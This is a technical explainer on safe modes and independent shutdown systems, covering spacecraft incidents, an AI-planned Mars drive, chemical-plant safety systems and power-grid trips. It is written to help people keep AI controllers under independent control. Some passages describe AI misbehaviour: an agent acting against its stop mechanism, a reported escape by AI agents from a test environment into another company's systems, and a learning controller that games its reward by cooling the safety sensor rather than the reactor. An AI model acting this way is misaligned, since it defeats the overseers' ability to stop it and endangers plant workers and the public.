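A broken receiver would leave the craft waiting forever for a command, so Cassini also had a countdown timer, usually set to several days, that restarted whenever a command arrived. If the timer ran out, the craft entered safe mode, waited 15 hours, and then tried its spare radio parts and other antennas in turn, pausing for five to seven hours between attempts so that controllers on Earth could try again. It repeated this cycle until a command got through. The robot Spot also reacts when check-ins stop, but it cuts its motor power because, unlike Cassini, it can sit on the ground.

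### Why safe mode needs power and control

NASA's software engineering handbook defines a spacecraft's safe state as one in which its temperature and orientation are stable, it can receive commands, it transmits a signal and it needs no immediate help. The craft must also be *power-positive*, meaning that it generates at least as much electricity as it uses.

Switching off equipment helps because the solar panels then don't have to point at the Sun as accurately. Suppose a craft's panels produce 1,000 watts when they face the Sun squarely, and the output falls with the cosine of the angle as they turn away. With its instruments on, the craft uses 900 watts and can tolerate a pointing error of 26 degrees. In safe mode it uses 300 watts and can tolerate an error of 72 degrees.

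Spinning flywheels called reaction wheels, or small thrusters, still have to hold the craft within that angle against the slight, constant push of sunlight. Heaters keep the propellant from freezing. Morgan warns that if it froze, the craft couldn't manoeuvre and would eventually drift out of line with Earth, ending all communication. Safe mode therefore lowers the risk for a limited time, but a spacecraft has no safe stopped state while its mission continues.

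NASA's handbook gives 14 days as a typical duration for safe mode, based on the interval between contacts, so that one missed contact doesn't become an emergency. It also reproduces a JPL rule that the spacecraft must keep detecting and handling faults while in safe mode, because an operating mistake may have put it there and a second fault can follow the first.

### When the craft has to carry on

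To enter orbit around a planet, a probe has to fire its engine at the right moment or it will fly past. Cassini's engine burned for 96 minutes at Saturn in 2004, when a signal took 84 minutes to reach Earth. If the engine had failed at the start, controllers would have found out when the burn was nearly due to end. A landing on Mars takes about seven minutes, and the craft cannot pause at any point.

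JPL calls these *critical events*. During them, the automatic protection has to put completing the event ahead of the safety of the craft. If a fault interrupts the commands for the burn, the software deals with the fault and then resumes them, whereas it must never restart an ordinary sequence by itself. Staff may also disable some monitors beforehand so that a faulty sensor can't abort the event. In the terms of Stolte and colleagues, the craft has to be fail-operational, or at least fail-degraded.

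A disabled monitor also misses real faults. That risk seems acceptable when stopping would lose the mission anyway, but stopping doesn't always do so. Japan's Akatsuki probe failed to enter orbit around Venus in 2010 and succeeded five years later, so a craft that survives a failed burn can still be useful. A mission team should estimate the chances of a second attempt before it decides which protections to switch off.

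### New Horizons: a stop with ten days to spare

NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, nine and a half years into its flight and ten days before it was due to pass Pluto. Its main computer was overloaded because it had to receive a large batch of commands while still compressing earlier scientific data, according to Vatican Observatory's *New Horizons Pluto Mission Recovered from Anomaly*. Astronomy's *NASA’s New Horizons to return to normal science operations after spacecraft anomaly* reports that the autopilot software put the craft into safe mode and had the backup computer restore contact with Earth.

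NASA traced the overload to a hard-to-detect timing flaw in the commands that staff had sent, and found no hardware or software fault. The safe mode worked because it reacted to the overload itself, whatever the cause.

The agency convened a review board the same afternoon. Each exchange with the craft took nine hours, so the three-day recovery allowed at most eight. New Horizons lost 30 observations, less than 1 percent of the science planned for 4 to 16 July, but none of the most important ones. Lakdawalla (2015), in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*, counts four days without science. The team had practice with safe mode, which the probe had entered nine times on its journey, according to Discover's *New Horizons Spacecraft Temporarily Loses Communication With Earth*.

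If the overload had come on 12 July, a three-day recovery would have lasted beyond the closest approach, and the probe couldn't have turned back. Morgan lists such encounters among the events that faults must not disrupt.

### Hitomi: a fallback that spun the craft apart

Hitomi broke up on 26 March 2016, five weeks after launch. JAXA's investigators reconstructed the accident from the satellite's last transmissions and from simulations, so parts of the account are estimates.

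The satellite worked out its orientation from gyroscopes, which measure rotation, and corrected their errors with a camera that tracks stars. Around 04:10 Japanese time, after a planned turn, the star camera dropped out while the software was still estimating the gyroscope error. The estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees an hour. The satellite was not rotating, so when the software used the reaction wheels to cancel that rotation, it set the satellite turning.

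The star camera soon recovered and gave the correct orientation. But the software was programmed to reject the camera's readings if they differed from its own estimate by more than one degree, and by then they did. At 21.7 degrees an hour, a one-degree difference builds up in less than three minutes.

The trigger for safe mode relied on the software's own estimate, which was wrong. A separate Sun sensor could have exposed the error, but the designers had left it out of the trigger because its accurate range was narrower than the range of angles in normal use. Including it might have interrupted observations needlessly.

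The satellite turned away from the Sun for almost six hours. Data from three contacts during that time showed an abnormal orientation, but ground controllers took no special action. The satellite's wheels kept accumulating angular momentum until they reached their limit shortly after 10:00, and the satellite then switched to a safe mode that used thrusters.

The thruster settings were wrong. Staff had recalculated them in February because the satellite was about to extend a long boom that would change its balance. An operator at a support company, doing the task for the first time, didn't know that some negative numbers had to be entered as positive. There was no manual, nobody checked the result on the simulator, and JAXA ordered the upload without noticing the error. The settings stayed on board for nearly four weeks, and when the thrusters fired to stop the satellite's rotation, they sped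 it up.

Before the fallback started, the satellite was turning so slowly that one full turn would have taken almost 17 hours. JAXA calculated that the solar panels would break off when the satellite was spinning at about 150 degrees a second, or one turn every 2.4 seconds. The panels did break off, probably at around 10:37, and so did the boom.

An earlier trigger might have saved the satellite even with the bad settings. JAXA's analysis describes a milder safe mode that uses the reaction wheels and resets the faulty estimate. If the Sun sensor had triggered this mode when the Sun was more than 30 degrees off, the wheels would still have had capacity to spare. The delay left only the safe mode with the bad settings.

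NASA lost its Lewis satellite in a similar way before Hitomi. Investigators cited in NASA's handbook blamed a technically flawed safe mode and a ground team that relied on it without proof that it worked.

### SOHO: staff who wouldn't wait

Radio signals take only five seconds to reach SOHO, a solar observatory and joint project of NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA), so staff could command it almost directly. In June 1998, their commands made it lose control. The joint NASA/ESA investigation (1998) found that nothing on board had failed beforehand.

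SOHO's safe mode was a hardwired circuit that kept the craft pointed at the Sun with thrusters, Sun sensors and one gyroscope, gyro A. Staff had stopped gyro A from spinning to reduce wear. The circuit depended on the main computer only for a software setting that would make the gyro spin up again when safe mode began. A modified command procedure left out this setting, and without the gyro the circuit was unstable.

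At 7:16 in the evening, US Eastern time, another gyroscope, gyro B, triggered safe mode by mistake because its sensitivity setting made any rotation look 20 times too fast. Staff corrected the setting but didn't notice that gyro A wasn't spinning. About two hours later, they began to return the craft to normal. The main computer then treated gyro A's meaningless signal as a drift and fired thrusters to correct it, which made the craft roll. Gyro B, now working properly, triggered safe mode again at 10:35.

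Gyro A showed no rotation, but gyro B did. The team quickly concluded that gyro B was broken and switched it off, which also removed the protection against excessive rolling. The thruster firings and the Sun sensor readings didn't fit gyro A's reading, but nobody compared them. A third safe mode began at 12:38, and the team lost contact about five minutes later.

The designers built safe mode to last at least 48 hours so that staff would have time to think. Staff began the first recovery after about two hours and the second after 46 minutes. The craft had also stored data from just before each entry into safe mode. Staff could have seen from it that the gyro had stopped, but nobody looked. The investigators blame a schedule with no slack and an emphasis on scientific results. A similar shortcut in March had caused a second entry into safe mode without lasting harm, which gave the team false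 confidence.

Engineers eventually regained control. ESA's *SOHO Recertification Board recommendations* (1998) reported that by December all the instruments were collecting good data, but the craft no longer had a spare roll gyroscope.

### A language model plans a drive on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover completed the first AI-planned drives on another planet. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* says the team used Anthropic's model Claude to analyse the images and data that human planners use. NASA says the model chose the waypoints, the fixed places where the rover takes up new instructions, without input from human route planners.

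Particle's news summary, *NASA Confirms Perseverance's First AI-Planned Drives on Mars*, reports that engineers made minor edits to the AI's plan and tested the commands on a simulated rover before sending them. It gives the drive distances as 210 and 246 metres, while Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes a path of roughly 400 metres.

The second drive took two and a half hours, at an average of about 1.6 metres a minute. Anthropic puts the one-way signal time at about 20 minutes, so the rover would have driven about 65 metres between sending a picture and receiving a command to stop in reply. A bad plan therefore has to be caught before it is sent, or by the rover itself.

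The model planned the route on Earth, so it didn't need to be part of the onboard protection. Under JPL's general practice, safe mode cancels a stored sequence whoever wrote it. But this separation leaves two gaps when an AI writes the commands. JPL doesn't usually require automatic protection to cover operators' mistakes, so a plan can be wrong without triggering a protective response. The 1995 practice also lets a stored sequence turn some protective responses on and off and change monitor limits. If a mission still works this way, a simple, separate program should reject any AI-written sequence that contains such commands.

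### Borrowing safe mode for machines on Earth

Many machines on Earth are also out of reach when something goes wrong. Suppose an AI runs the pumps of a remote reservoir, and a storm can cut the data link and keep staff away for 36 hours. The same storm may also confuse the AI. The station needs a fallback that starts by itself, like a drone's lost-link procedure, and can hold the water at a safe level for well over 36 hours. If the reservoir would still overflow after 20 hours, no trigger can prevent it, and the owner needs a larger spillway or someone on site.

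The trigger should use a measurement that the AI neither produces nor filters, such as a float switch in the reservoir. The monitor in run-time assurance must be independent in the same way, and Hitomi lacked this independence. A float switch set cautiously will sometimes interrupt a pump that was working well, so the pumping station's designers will be tempted, as Hitomi's were, to accept less protection in return for fewer interruptions.

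Whenever someone replaces a pump or changes a setting, they should rerun the fallback with the new values, at least in a simulator. Changes to the plant can break a fallback that nobody has touched, and it may be months before anyone needs it. When a new version of the AI is installed, they should also check that it hasn't gained access to the fallback's settings.

Some work may have to continue through a fault, as an orbit insertion does. People should define the periods when this applies in advance, with a fixed end. The AI shouldn't be able to declare or extend one, since that would let it disable the mechanism for stopping it.

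Finally, the owner has to protect the time that the fallback provides. The AI should stay disconnected until a named person has found the cause. That person needs the data from before the fault and a minimum waiting time that a manager can't waive to catch up on lost production. A spacecraft in safe mode usually endangers nobody nearby, so little is lost by waiting except science. At a pumping station that supplies a town, waiting may be expensive, and the pressure to restart will be stronger than it was at SOHO.

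## Keeping the shutdown system separate from the controller in a chemical plant

A chemical plant needs a shutdown system that works independently of its AI controller, just as a remote reservoir can have a float switch that controls the pumps directly in case the AI is faulty. A single switch is rarely enough for a plant, though, because shutting everything off at once can cause the chemical release that the system is meant to prevent.

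### Why the main switch is dangerous

Suppose that a reactor holds 5 tonnes of liquid at 80 °C. The chemicals in it give off 500 kilowatts of heat as they react, and cooling water in a jacket around the vessel carries the same amount away. If the cooling stops, the liquid warms by about 3 °C a minute at first. Many reactions go roughly twice as fast for every 10 °C, so the warming speeds up. Ignoring the fact that the chemicals eventually run out, the time until the temperature shoots up without limit is

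$$t = \frac{10}{3 \times \ln 2} \approx 4.8 \text{ minutes}$$

The first 10 degrees of the temperature rise take 2.4 minutes, the next 10 take 1.2 and the next 10 take 0.6. If an operator reacts when the reading is 10 degrees too high, half of the process safety time has already passed. Engineers call this accelerating rise a *runaway reaction*, and it can burst the vessel.

A switch that cuts all power to this reactor stops the feed pump, which helps, but it also stops the cooling pump and the stirrer. Without stirring, the heat in the middle of the vessel no longer reaches the cooled wall. Unreacted chemicals may also settle in a layer and react all at once when somebody restarts the stirrer.

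Releasing pressure causes similar trouble. Plants often send unwanted gas to a flare, a tall stack that burns it. Suppose the flare can burn 40 kilograms a second and each of three vessels releases 25 kilograms a second when its vent first opens. The flare can handle the gas if the vents open one after another, but opening all three together would send it almost twice its capacity.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) contrasts a chemical plant with an escalator, where anyone can press the red button and stopping is generally safe. In the plant, the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so it has to be stopped in an order that engineers have worked out beforehand. Perez calls this a *sequenced shutdown*.

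### An emergency shutdown in order

For the reactor above, a typical sequence might go like this:

1. **Isolate.** Valves close on the feed, the catalyst and any steam heating, and cut the reactor off from the equipment around it.
2. **Remove heat.** Emergency cooling water flows at the full rate, and the stirrer keeps turning on backup power.
3. **Depressurise or quench.** If the temperature still rises, a vent releases gas at a controlled rate, or a tank empties cold liquid or a reaction-stopping chemical into the vessel.
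4. **Make inert.** Nitrogen replaces the flammable vapour above the liquid. Otherwise the vessel could draw in air as it cools, and the mixture could explode.

The shutdown can fail if its steps happen in the wrong order. If the vent opens before the isolation valves close, the neighbouring equipment keeps feeding gas into the reactor. If nitrogen flows in before the vent has lowered the pressure, it raises the pressure further.

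Engineers usually fit each valve with a spring that moves it to a chosen position when power fails, closed for the feed and open for the cooling water. Perez notes that this is the dominant practice in industry, though the main standard does not require it. The positions have to suit the whole sequence, or the plant can lose cooling, as Fukushima's Unit 1 did when valves closed as designed. The stirrer stops without power, so it needs a battery or a generator, or the designers have to provide a quench tank that empties by gravity and mixes without the stirrer.

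As with any fallback, none of these steps should depend on the AI, even if it normally decides how much cooling the reactor gets.

### What US rules require in writing

US plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals must have written shutdown procedures. The Environmental Protection Agency's rule, which appears as *Operating procedures* in eCFR, an online edition of the federal regulations, covers each phase of operation. The employer must state the conditions that require an emergency shutdown and assign responsibility for it to "qualified operators", so that it happens safely and in time. Normal shutdown and the startup after an emergency shutdown need their own written steps. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) uses the same wording in its workplace rule, which the US Department of Energy reprints in DOE (2004).

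Another part of the eCFR requires plants to write down safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure and flow, and to evaluate what happens if the process goes outside them. A buyer of an AI controller can start from these limits when deciding what the AI may command.

Perez describes how the authority to stop work has developed. Federal law allows the people needed for a safe and orderly shutdown to stay even when a court halts a workplace because of imminent danger. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

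These rules were written for plants that people run. Where an AI runs part of the plant, withdrawing the AI's authority and shutting the plant down each need separate written conditions, a separate button and a named role. An operator who distrusts the AI but can only shut down the whole plant may hesitate, because every emergency shutdown carries risks.

### The control system and the safety system

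The *basic process control system* (BPCS) runs the plant from minute to minute. In the example, it keeps the reactor at 80 °C by adjusting the cooling water, and an AI controller either sets its targets or takes over part of its job. The *safety instrumented system* (SIS) acts only if the temperature passes a limit such as 95 °C, when it trips the reactor (starts the shutdown automatically). It has its own thermometer, simple logic device and valves.

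IEC 61511, the main international standard for safety instrumented systems (SIS) in the process industry, sets requirements for designing, installing, operating and maintaining them. According to IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the aim is an SIS that people can trust to bring the process to a safe state and keep it there. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, lists four places to look for separation: the sensors, the logic device, the valves and other final elements, and the wiring.

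The same guidance describes four ways to arrange the logic devices. In an *air-gapped* design, which the Association calls a legacy concept, the two systems have separate hardware, networks and engineering software, often from different suppliers. *Interfaced* systems are separate but exchange data. *Integrated* systems typically also share a network and engineering tools. In a *common* design, one device does both jobs. Plants have moved towards the less separated designs because they are cheaper and easier to run.

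IEC 61511 allows the control system to share some equipment with the safety instrumented system (SIS), provided the control system can't compromise the SIS. In the Kenexis podcast, engineering consultant Ed Marszal describes the standard as "backpedaling" on separation. Equipment that can disable a safety function still has to meet the standard's requirements for that function, so a shared valve must satisfy the highest safety level of any function that uses it. If the failure of a shared device would both cause an emergency and disable the response to it, designers have to show by analysis that the remaining risk is acceptable.

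Maintenance mistakes can undo a separation that looks sound on a wiring diagram. A technician who misunderstands a type of thermometer may wrongly calibrate both the controller's thermometer and the shutdown system's on the same afternoon. The plant should assign the two calibrations to different people or schedule them on different days, and have someone compare the readings afterwards. Operators also need a way to see that a safety function is switched off for repair, and a deadline for switching it back on.

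### How reliable is the safety system?

SIL 2, the level claimed for the humanoid robot's monitor, is one of four bands of *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that a safety function fails when the plant needs it:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Fails at most about once in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 demands |
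| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 demands |

A valve that hasn't moved for a year may have seized, and nobody will know until somebody tests it or the plant needs it. If such hidden dangerous faults occur at a rate λ and staff test the function at intervals of *T*, a fault stays hidden for half an interval on average. This gives the usual approximation for a single channel:

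$$PFD \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

If a function develops a hidden dangerous fault once in 50 years and is tested every year, its probability of failure is 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01, which is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Testing every three months lowers the figure to 0.0025, and testing every three years raises it to 0.03. So anyone who lengthens the test interval, including an AI that schedules maintenance, also changes the safety level.

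The approximation works only when λ*T* is small. It also assumes that each test finds every hidden fault and leaves the equipment working.

### What independence is worth

Suppose the controller fails dangerously once in ten years and the SIS fails on 1 percent of demands. If the two failures are independent, an accident happens 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years.

Now suppose that a fraction *c* of the controller's failures also disables the SIS. With λ_C for the controller's failure rate and *p* for the chance that the SIS fails by itself, the accident rate is

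$$f = \lambda_C\,[\,c + (1-c)\,p\,]$$

With *c* at 5 percent, this is 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.0095), or about 0.006 a year, six times worse. Buying a better SIS hardly helps:

| Controller failures that also disable the SIS | SIS fails on 1% of demands | SIS fails on 0.1% of demands |
|---|---|---|
| None | once in 1,000 years | once in 10,000 years |
| 1% | once in 500 years | once in 910 years |
| 5% | once in 170 years | once in 200 years |
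| 20% | once in 48 years | once in 50 years |

In the third row, the better SIS is certified as ten times more reliable but makes the plant only about 17 percent safer. Most of the risk comes from what the SIS shares with the controller, just as a shared software fault accounts for most of the risk in redundant aircraft channels.

The fraction *c* of dangerous controller failures that disable the shutdown system too is also nearly impossible to measure. If the controller fails dangerously once every ten years and *c* is 5 percent, a plant would have to run for about 200 years to expect one shared failure. A good safety record therefore cannot show that *c* is small. Designers have to argue that it is by listing everything the two systems have in common and removing what they can.

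The once-in-ten-years figure is realistic for an ordinary control system. IEC 61511 doesn't let analysts assume that a control system built outside the standard fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. A supplier who claims a much lower rate for an AI controller should have to justify giving it more credit than conventional equipment that has been in use for decades.

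### Buncefield: two safeguards and neither working

On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began flowing through a pipeline into Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. The tank had a gauge that was meant to show the level in the control room and trigger three alarms. It also had an independent high-level switch, which was supposed to close the pipeline valves and sound an alarm if the gauge or the staff failed. *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators for major hazards, describes how both the gauge and the switch failed.

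At 3:05 in the morning, the level gauge on a petrol tank stuck. The reading on the screen stayed constant while the tank kept filling, and none of the three alarms could sound because they all depended on that gauge. Petrol began to spill from the roof at 5:37, and the high-level switch did not operate. The vapour formed a cloud about 360 metres across, which exploded shortly after 6:01. More than 40 people were injured, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday.

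The switch had a lever for testing, which needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The maker hadn't explained this to the installer, Motherwell Control Systems, whose staff seem to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering. They left it off, and after a test the lever could stay in, or fall into, a position that disabled the switch. A test could therefore create a hidden fault that remained until somebody noticed, whereas the formula above assumes that testing removes such faults.

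The two safeguards were separate devices, but they depended on the same contractor, since Motherwell also maintained the gauge, and on the same managers, who didn't track faults in either. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by hand and didn't always log the fault. Having two safeguards also made weaknesses in each easier to tolerate, since staff could assume the other would work.

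The control-room screen had a red emergency "stop" button that should have closed the valves at the tanks, but the installers had never connected it. Some supervisors didn't know this, and Motherwell never tested the button. To stop the pipeline, staff had to phone another terminal, rely on the high-level switch or use a call point on a neighbouring site.

A simple comparison of the gauge reading with the filling data could have caught the stuck gauge. In the roughly two and a half hours between the gauge sticking and the overflow, the level should have risen by almost a quarter of the tank's capacity, at the 550 cubic metres an hour the investigators give as a rate for that pipeline. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level didn't match the filling data, but the site hadn't upgraded. An AI could help a plant with checks like this without controlling anything.

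Courts convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to *Buncefield response* by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

### When somebody attacks the safety system

The independence calculation covers only accidents. An attacker can disable the SIS and then cause the failure it should catch, in which case the shared fraction is close to 100 percent. Perez describes malware, later named Triton, that investigators found in a Saudi Arabian petrochemical plant in 2017. It was designed to reprogram the safety controllers, and was found because it accidentally shut the plant down.

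The plant was lucky to discover the attack, since a safety system that an attacker has quietly disabled looks the same as a working one until it is needed. The case shows why a software-based SIS needs its own protected network and why changing its program should require physical access, for example to turn a key on the device. An AI controller connected to the SIS would give attackers another way in, even if the AI itself worked perfectly.

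Perez adds that a capable AI agent may act against the mechanism for stopping it. He points to the OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The risk is much smaller with a reinforcement learning controller that can only set two valves, as at Yokkaichi, than with a general agent that has tools and network access. In both cases, the AI should have no way to send anything to the SIS.

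### What separation means when the controller is an AI

An AI controller and the safety system can share elements that a wiring diagram doesn't show, so the list of shared elements has to be longer than for a conventional controller.

The SIS should have its own sensors. If it shares a thermometer with the AI and deposits make that thermometer read 20 degrees low, the AI will warm the reactor until the reading is back at 80 °C. The liquid is then at 100 °C, five degrees above the trip limit, but the SIS does not trip because its reading is also 80 °C. Separate thermometers prevent this, and an alarm on the difference between them reveals the fault early. The SIS can send a copy of its reading to the control system for this comparison, provided that no data flows from the control system to the SIS.

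If a learning controller's training rewards output and penalises trips, it could in principle learn to keep the safety thermometer cool without keeping the reactor cool, for instance by favouring a cold feed stream that flows past the thermometer. This could happen with no fault in either the controller or the shutdown system. Placing safety thermometers in more than one spot makes this harder, as does excluding the safety reading from the AI's inputs during training.

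Engineers might also train the AI on a simulator and then use the same simulator to choose the trip limit. If the simulator underestimates how much heat the reaction gives off above 90 °C, the AI will run the reaction too readily at those temperatures and the limit will be too high. Engineers should base the trip limit on something else, such as laboratory measurements of the reaction.

An engineer may also use the same language model to adjust the controller, propose trip limits and program the safety logic. A misunderstanding about units or which way a valve fails would then end up in all three. A person who hasn't seen the model's answer should derive the trip limits, and staff should test the finished trip on the actual equipment.

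*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with agencies from six other countries, recommends pushing data from the plant's control network to the AI without giving the AI lasting access to that network. This suits an AI that only advises, but one that controls valves has to send commands back. Its connection should reach only the control system, which checks each command against fixed limits.

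### Should AI be part of the safety system?

The question so far has been how to keep the AI out of the SIS. Some engineers would like to put AI into it.

In voluntary guidance, CISA and its partners write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. Their reasons are that it can be unreliable and invent answers. They also warn that AI may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure. They advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, plan how to bypass or replace the AI, and limit its active control without a human in the loop.

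The agencies' list of possible uses includes small, pre-trained models in local controllers for tasks such as "maintaining a known safe state", so the guidance doesn't ban machine learning near safety functions. Treating these models differently from language models is reasonable because a small model with a fixed job is much easier to test, but the guidance doesn't say how much testing would be enough.

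The standards bodies haven't settled this. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. It distinguishes AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control, and AI that helps to design safety functions. According to the report, mature safety standards don't deal with AI, and some explicitly forbid it. A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, keeps this scope, according to a project description from BSI. Buyers can't yet simply ask suppliers to comply with it. Its first part is meant to contain requirements, but in April 2026 the comment period had only just closed on a committee draft of the third part, which covers examples.

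The case for using AI in the safety function is that a fixed limit reacts late. In the reactor above, the SIS acts only at 95 °C, when the temperature has been rising for more than three minutes and less than two minutes remain. A model that compares heat produced with heat removed might detect the loss of cooling within seconds. A camera with image recognition might detect a vapour cloud like the one at Buncefield before any gas detector does. The ISO/IEC report mentions that AI could offer new ways of reducing risk.

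The case against rests on proof. Engineers can estimate how often a thermometer or a valve fails, and they can test a trip any day by feeding it a false high reading. The equivalent test of a learned detector shows that its hardware works and says little about a kind of runaway that was absent from its training. To show from results alone, with 95 percent confidence, that a function fails on fewer than 1 percent of demands, it has to succeed about 300 times in a row:

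$$0.99^{n} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 299$$

For SIL 3 the figure is about 3,000 demands. At one real demand every ten years, even 300 would take 3,000 plant-years. Simulated demands are quicker to collect, but their value depends on the simulator. The ISO/IEC report warns that if a detector keeps learning, its behaviour moves away from what the engineers tested. The count should therefore start again after every retraining.

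Drawing on decades of work on critical systems, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, conclude that a weakly proven component needs a well-proven one to compensate, which is the principle behind run-time assurance. They criticise AI companies for relying on adjustments to the model itself, which they compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They also say that accidents in modern aircraft have come from mistakes about what the system had to guard against, rather than from software that failed to meet its specification. Similarly, a separate SIS does not protect against a hazard its designers failed to identify, even if its trip is perfectly reliable.

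The best argument for letting AI contribute to the shutdown system is that it can protect against hazards the engineers missed, and this doesn't require giving up the conventional trip. The plant can trip if either the fixed limit or the AI detector calls for it, so the AI can never prevent or delay the ordinary trip. Designers should claim no credit for the AI detector in the reliability calculation. Its signal should reach the safety instrumented system (SIS) through a single one-way contact that can only signal a trip, and the detector should use a different model from the one controlling the plant.

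Needless trips limit how useful this arrangement is, because each one puts the plant through a shutdown and a restart. If the detector raises false alarms too often, it should alert an operator instead of tripping the plant. For the reactor that loses its cooling, a warning after ten seconds still leaves the operator more than four minutes to respond, and the fixed limit at 95 °C still applies if nobody does.

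## Setting disconnection limits in a power grid

When a generator disconnects from a power grid to protect itself, the others have to make up its output, and the sudden change can push some of them past their own limits. A grid therefore needs rules about when a generator must stay connected as well as when it may disconnect.

### Why supply and demand have to match

The wires of a grid store almost no electricity, so generators must supply at every moment what customers use, plus what the wires lose as heat. In coal, gas, nuclear and hydroelectric plants, heavy rotors turn in step with the alternating current, which completes 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. If a power station stops supplying power, the remaining rotors first make up the shortfall from their rotational energy, which slows them down and lowers the frequency across the whole grid.

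The stored energy *E* is proportional to the square of the frequency *f*. Setting the rate at which *E* falls equal to the lost power Δ*P* gives the rate at which the frequency falls:

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{\Delta P \, f}{2E}$$

Suppose a grid running at 50 Hz loses 1.8 gigawatts (GW) of generation while its rotors store 200 gigawatt-seconds. The frequency falls by 1.8 × 50 / 400 = 0.225 Hz a second. If nothing responds, it takes about five seconds to reach 48.8 Hz, the level at which Britain starts cutting off customers. If another 1 GW of generation disconnects, the fall speeds up to 0.35 Hz a second.

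| Power lost | 200 GW·s stored | Time to 48.8 Hz | 100 GW·s stored | Time to 48.8 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 0.125 Hz/s | 9.6 s | 0.25 Hz/s | 4.8 s |
| 1.8 GW | 0.225 Hz/s | 5.3 s | 0.45 Hz/s | 2.7 s |
| 2.8 GW | 0.35 Hz/s | 3.4 s | 0.70 Hz/s | 1.7 s |

The columns for 100 gigawatt-seconds matter more each year because grids have less stored energy as wind turbines and solar panels replace conventional plants. Wind turbines and solar panels mostly connect through electronics called inverters, which normally add nothing to the stored energy.

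In real grids, operators keep some power stations and batteries below full output so that they can raise it within seconds. But nobody in a control room can diagnose a fault and act on it in five seconds, so automatic relays respond instead, using limits that engineers chose long before.

### What a trip protects

Relays disconnect a generator from the grid to protect it from damage. Turbine blades can vibrate and crack if they run for long at the wrong speed, and too high a voltage can destroy insulation. Owners have good reason to disconnect early, because repairs to a large machine may take many months and the owner would pay for them, but would pay for little of the damage a blackout does to everyone else.

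The order of the limits therefore matters as much as their values. In Britain, automatic load shedding, which disconnects blocks of customers, starts at 48.8 Hz and proceeds in steps down to 47.8 Hz. Large generators have to stay connected down to 47.5 Hz and for a short time below that. If an owner set a generator to trip at 49 Hz, its relay would work as the owner intended, but the generator would disconnect before any customers lost power, and the frequency would then fall faster for the remaining generators.

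### North America, 14 August 2003

The joint US–Canadian task force that investigated the 2003 blackout traced it to northern Ohio. A generating unit near Cleveland tripped at 13:31. Alarm software at the local utility, FirstEnergy, failed at 14:14, and the operators there didn't notice. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and tripped, although none was carrying more than its rated load. Those trips were correct, since a line touching a tree causes a short circuit, but each one moved more power onto the remaining lines.

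At 16:05:57 another major line tripped without any short circuit. Its relay detected short circuits by high current and low voltage, which the overload also produced. Over the next seven minutes, the failure spread through eight US states and Ontario. More than 500 generating units shut down and about 50 million people lost power.

The task force found that some generators had tripped in conditions that didn't justify it. Many others had settings that weren't coordinated with load shedding, which made it less effective. Nine US nuclear reactors were among the generators that tripped, according to The Vanguard USA's *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers*. When a reactor trips in a blackout, the grid loses a source of power, and the reactor itself needs electricity to remove its decay heat.

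### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

Lightning struck a transmission line north of London at 16:52:33. The line's protection cleared the fault in about a tenth of a second, which should have been the end of it. The grid operator's technical report gives the following sequence:

| Time after the strike | What disconnected | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | Small local generators | 150 MW |
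| Under 1 second | Most of the output of the Hornsea One wind farm | 887 MW |
| About 1 second | Steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant | 1,131 MW |
| Next few seconds | More small local generators | 1,481 MW |
| 58 seconds | First gas turbine at Little Barford | 1,691 MW |
| 76 seconds | Load shedding starts at 48.8 Hz | |
| 85 seconds | Second gas turbine at Little Barford | 1,878 MW |

The operator was holding about 1,000 MW in reserve, enough to cover the largest single loss it expected. Because of this reserve, the frequency took 76 seconds to reach 48.8 Hz instead of five.

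The 350 MW of small generators in the fourth row tripped because the frequency fell too quickly. Their relays disconnected them when it changed by more than 0.125 Hz a second. Engineers had taken such a rapid change as a sign that a generator was cut off from the main grid and might be feeding a line that repair crews believed to be dead. When the relays were new, only a local fault was likely to cause a change that fast. In a grid with less stored energy, the loss of one large power station can cause it too, as the table of rates shows.

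Load shedding cut off about a million customers, and all of them had power again within 45 minutes. Rail passengers waited longer because about 60 trains of one family had shut themselves down when the frequency dropped below 49 Hz. Drivers could restart roughly half of the trains, but the rest had to wait on the line for a technician.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout began with too much voltage. Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid in every cycle without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, while a long, lightly loaded high-voltage line supplies it and raises the voltage.

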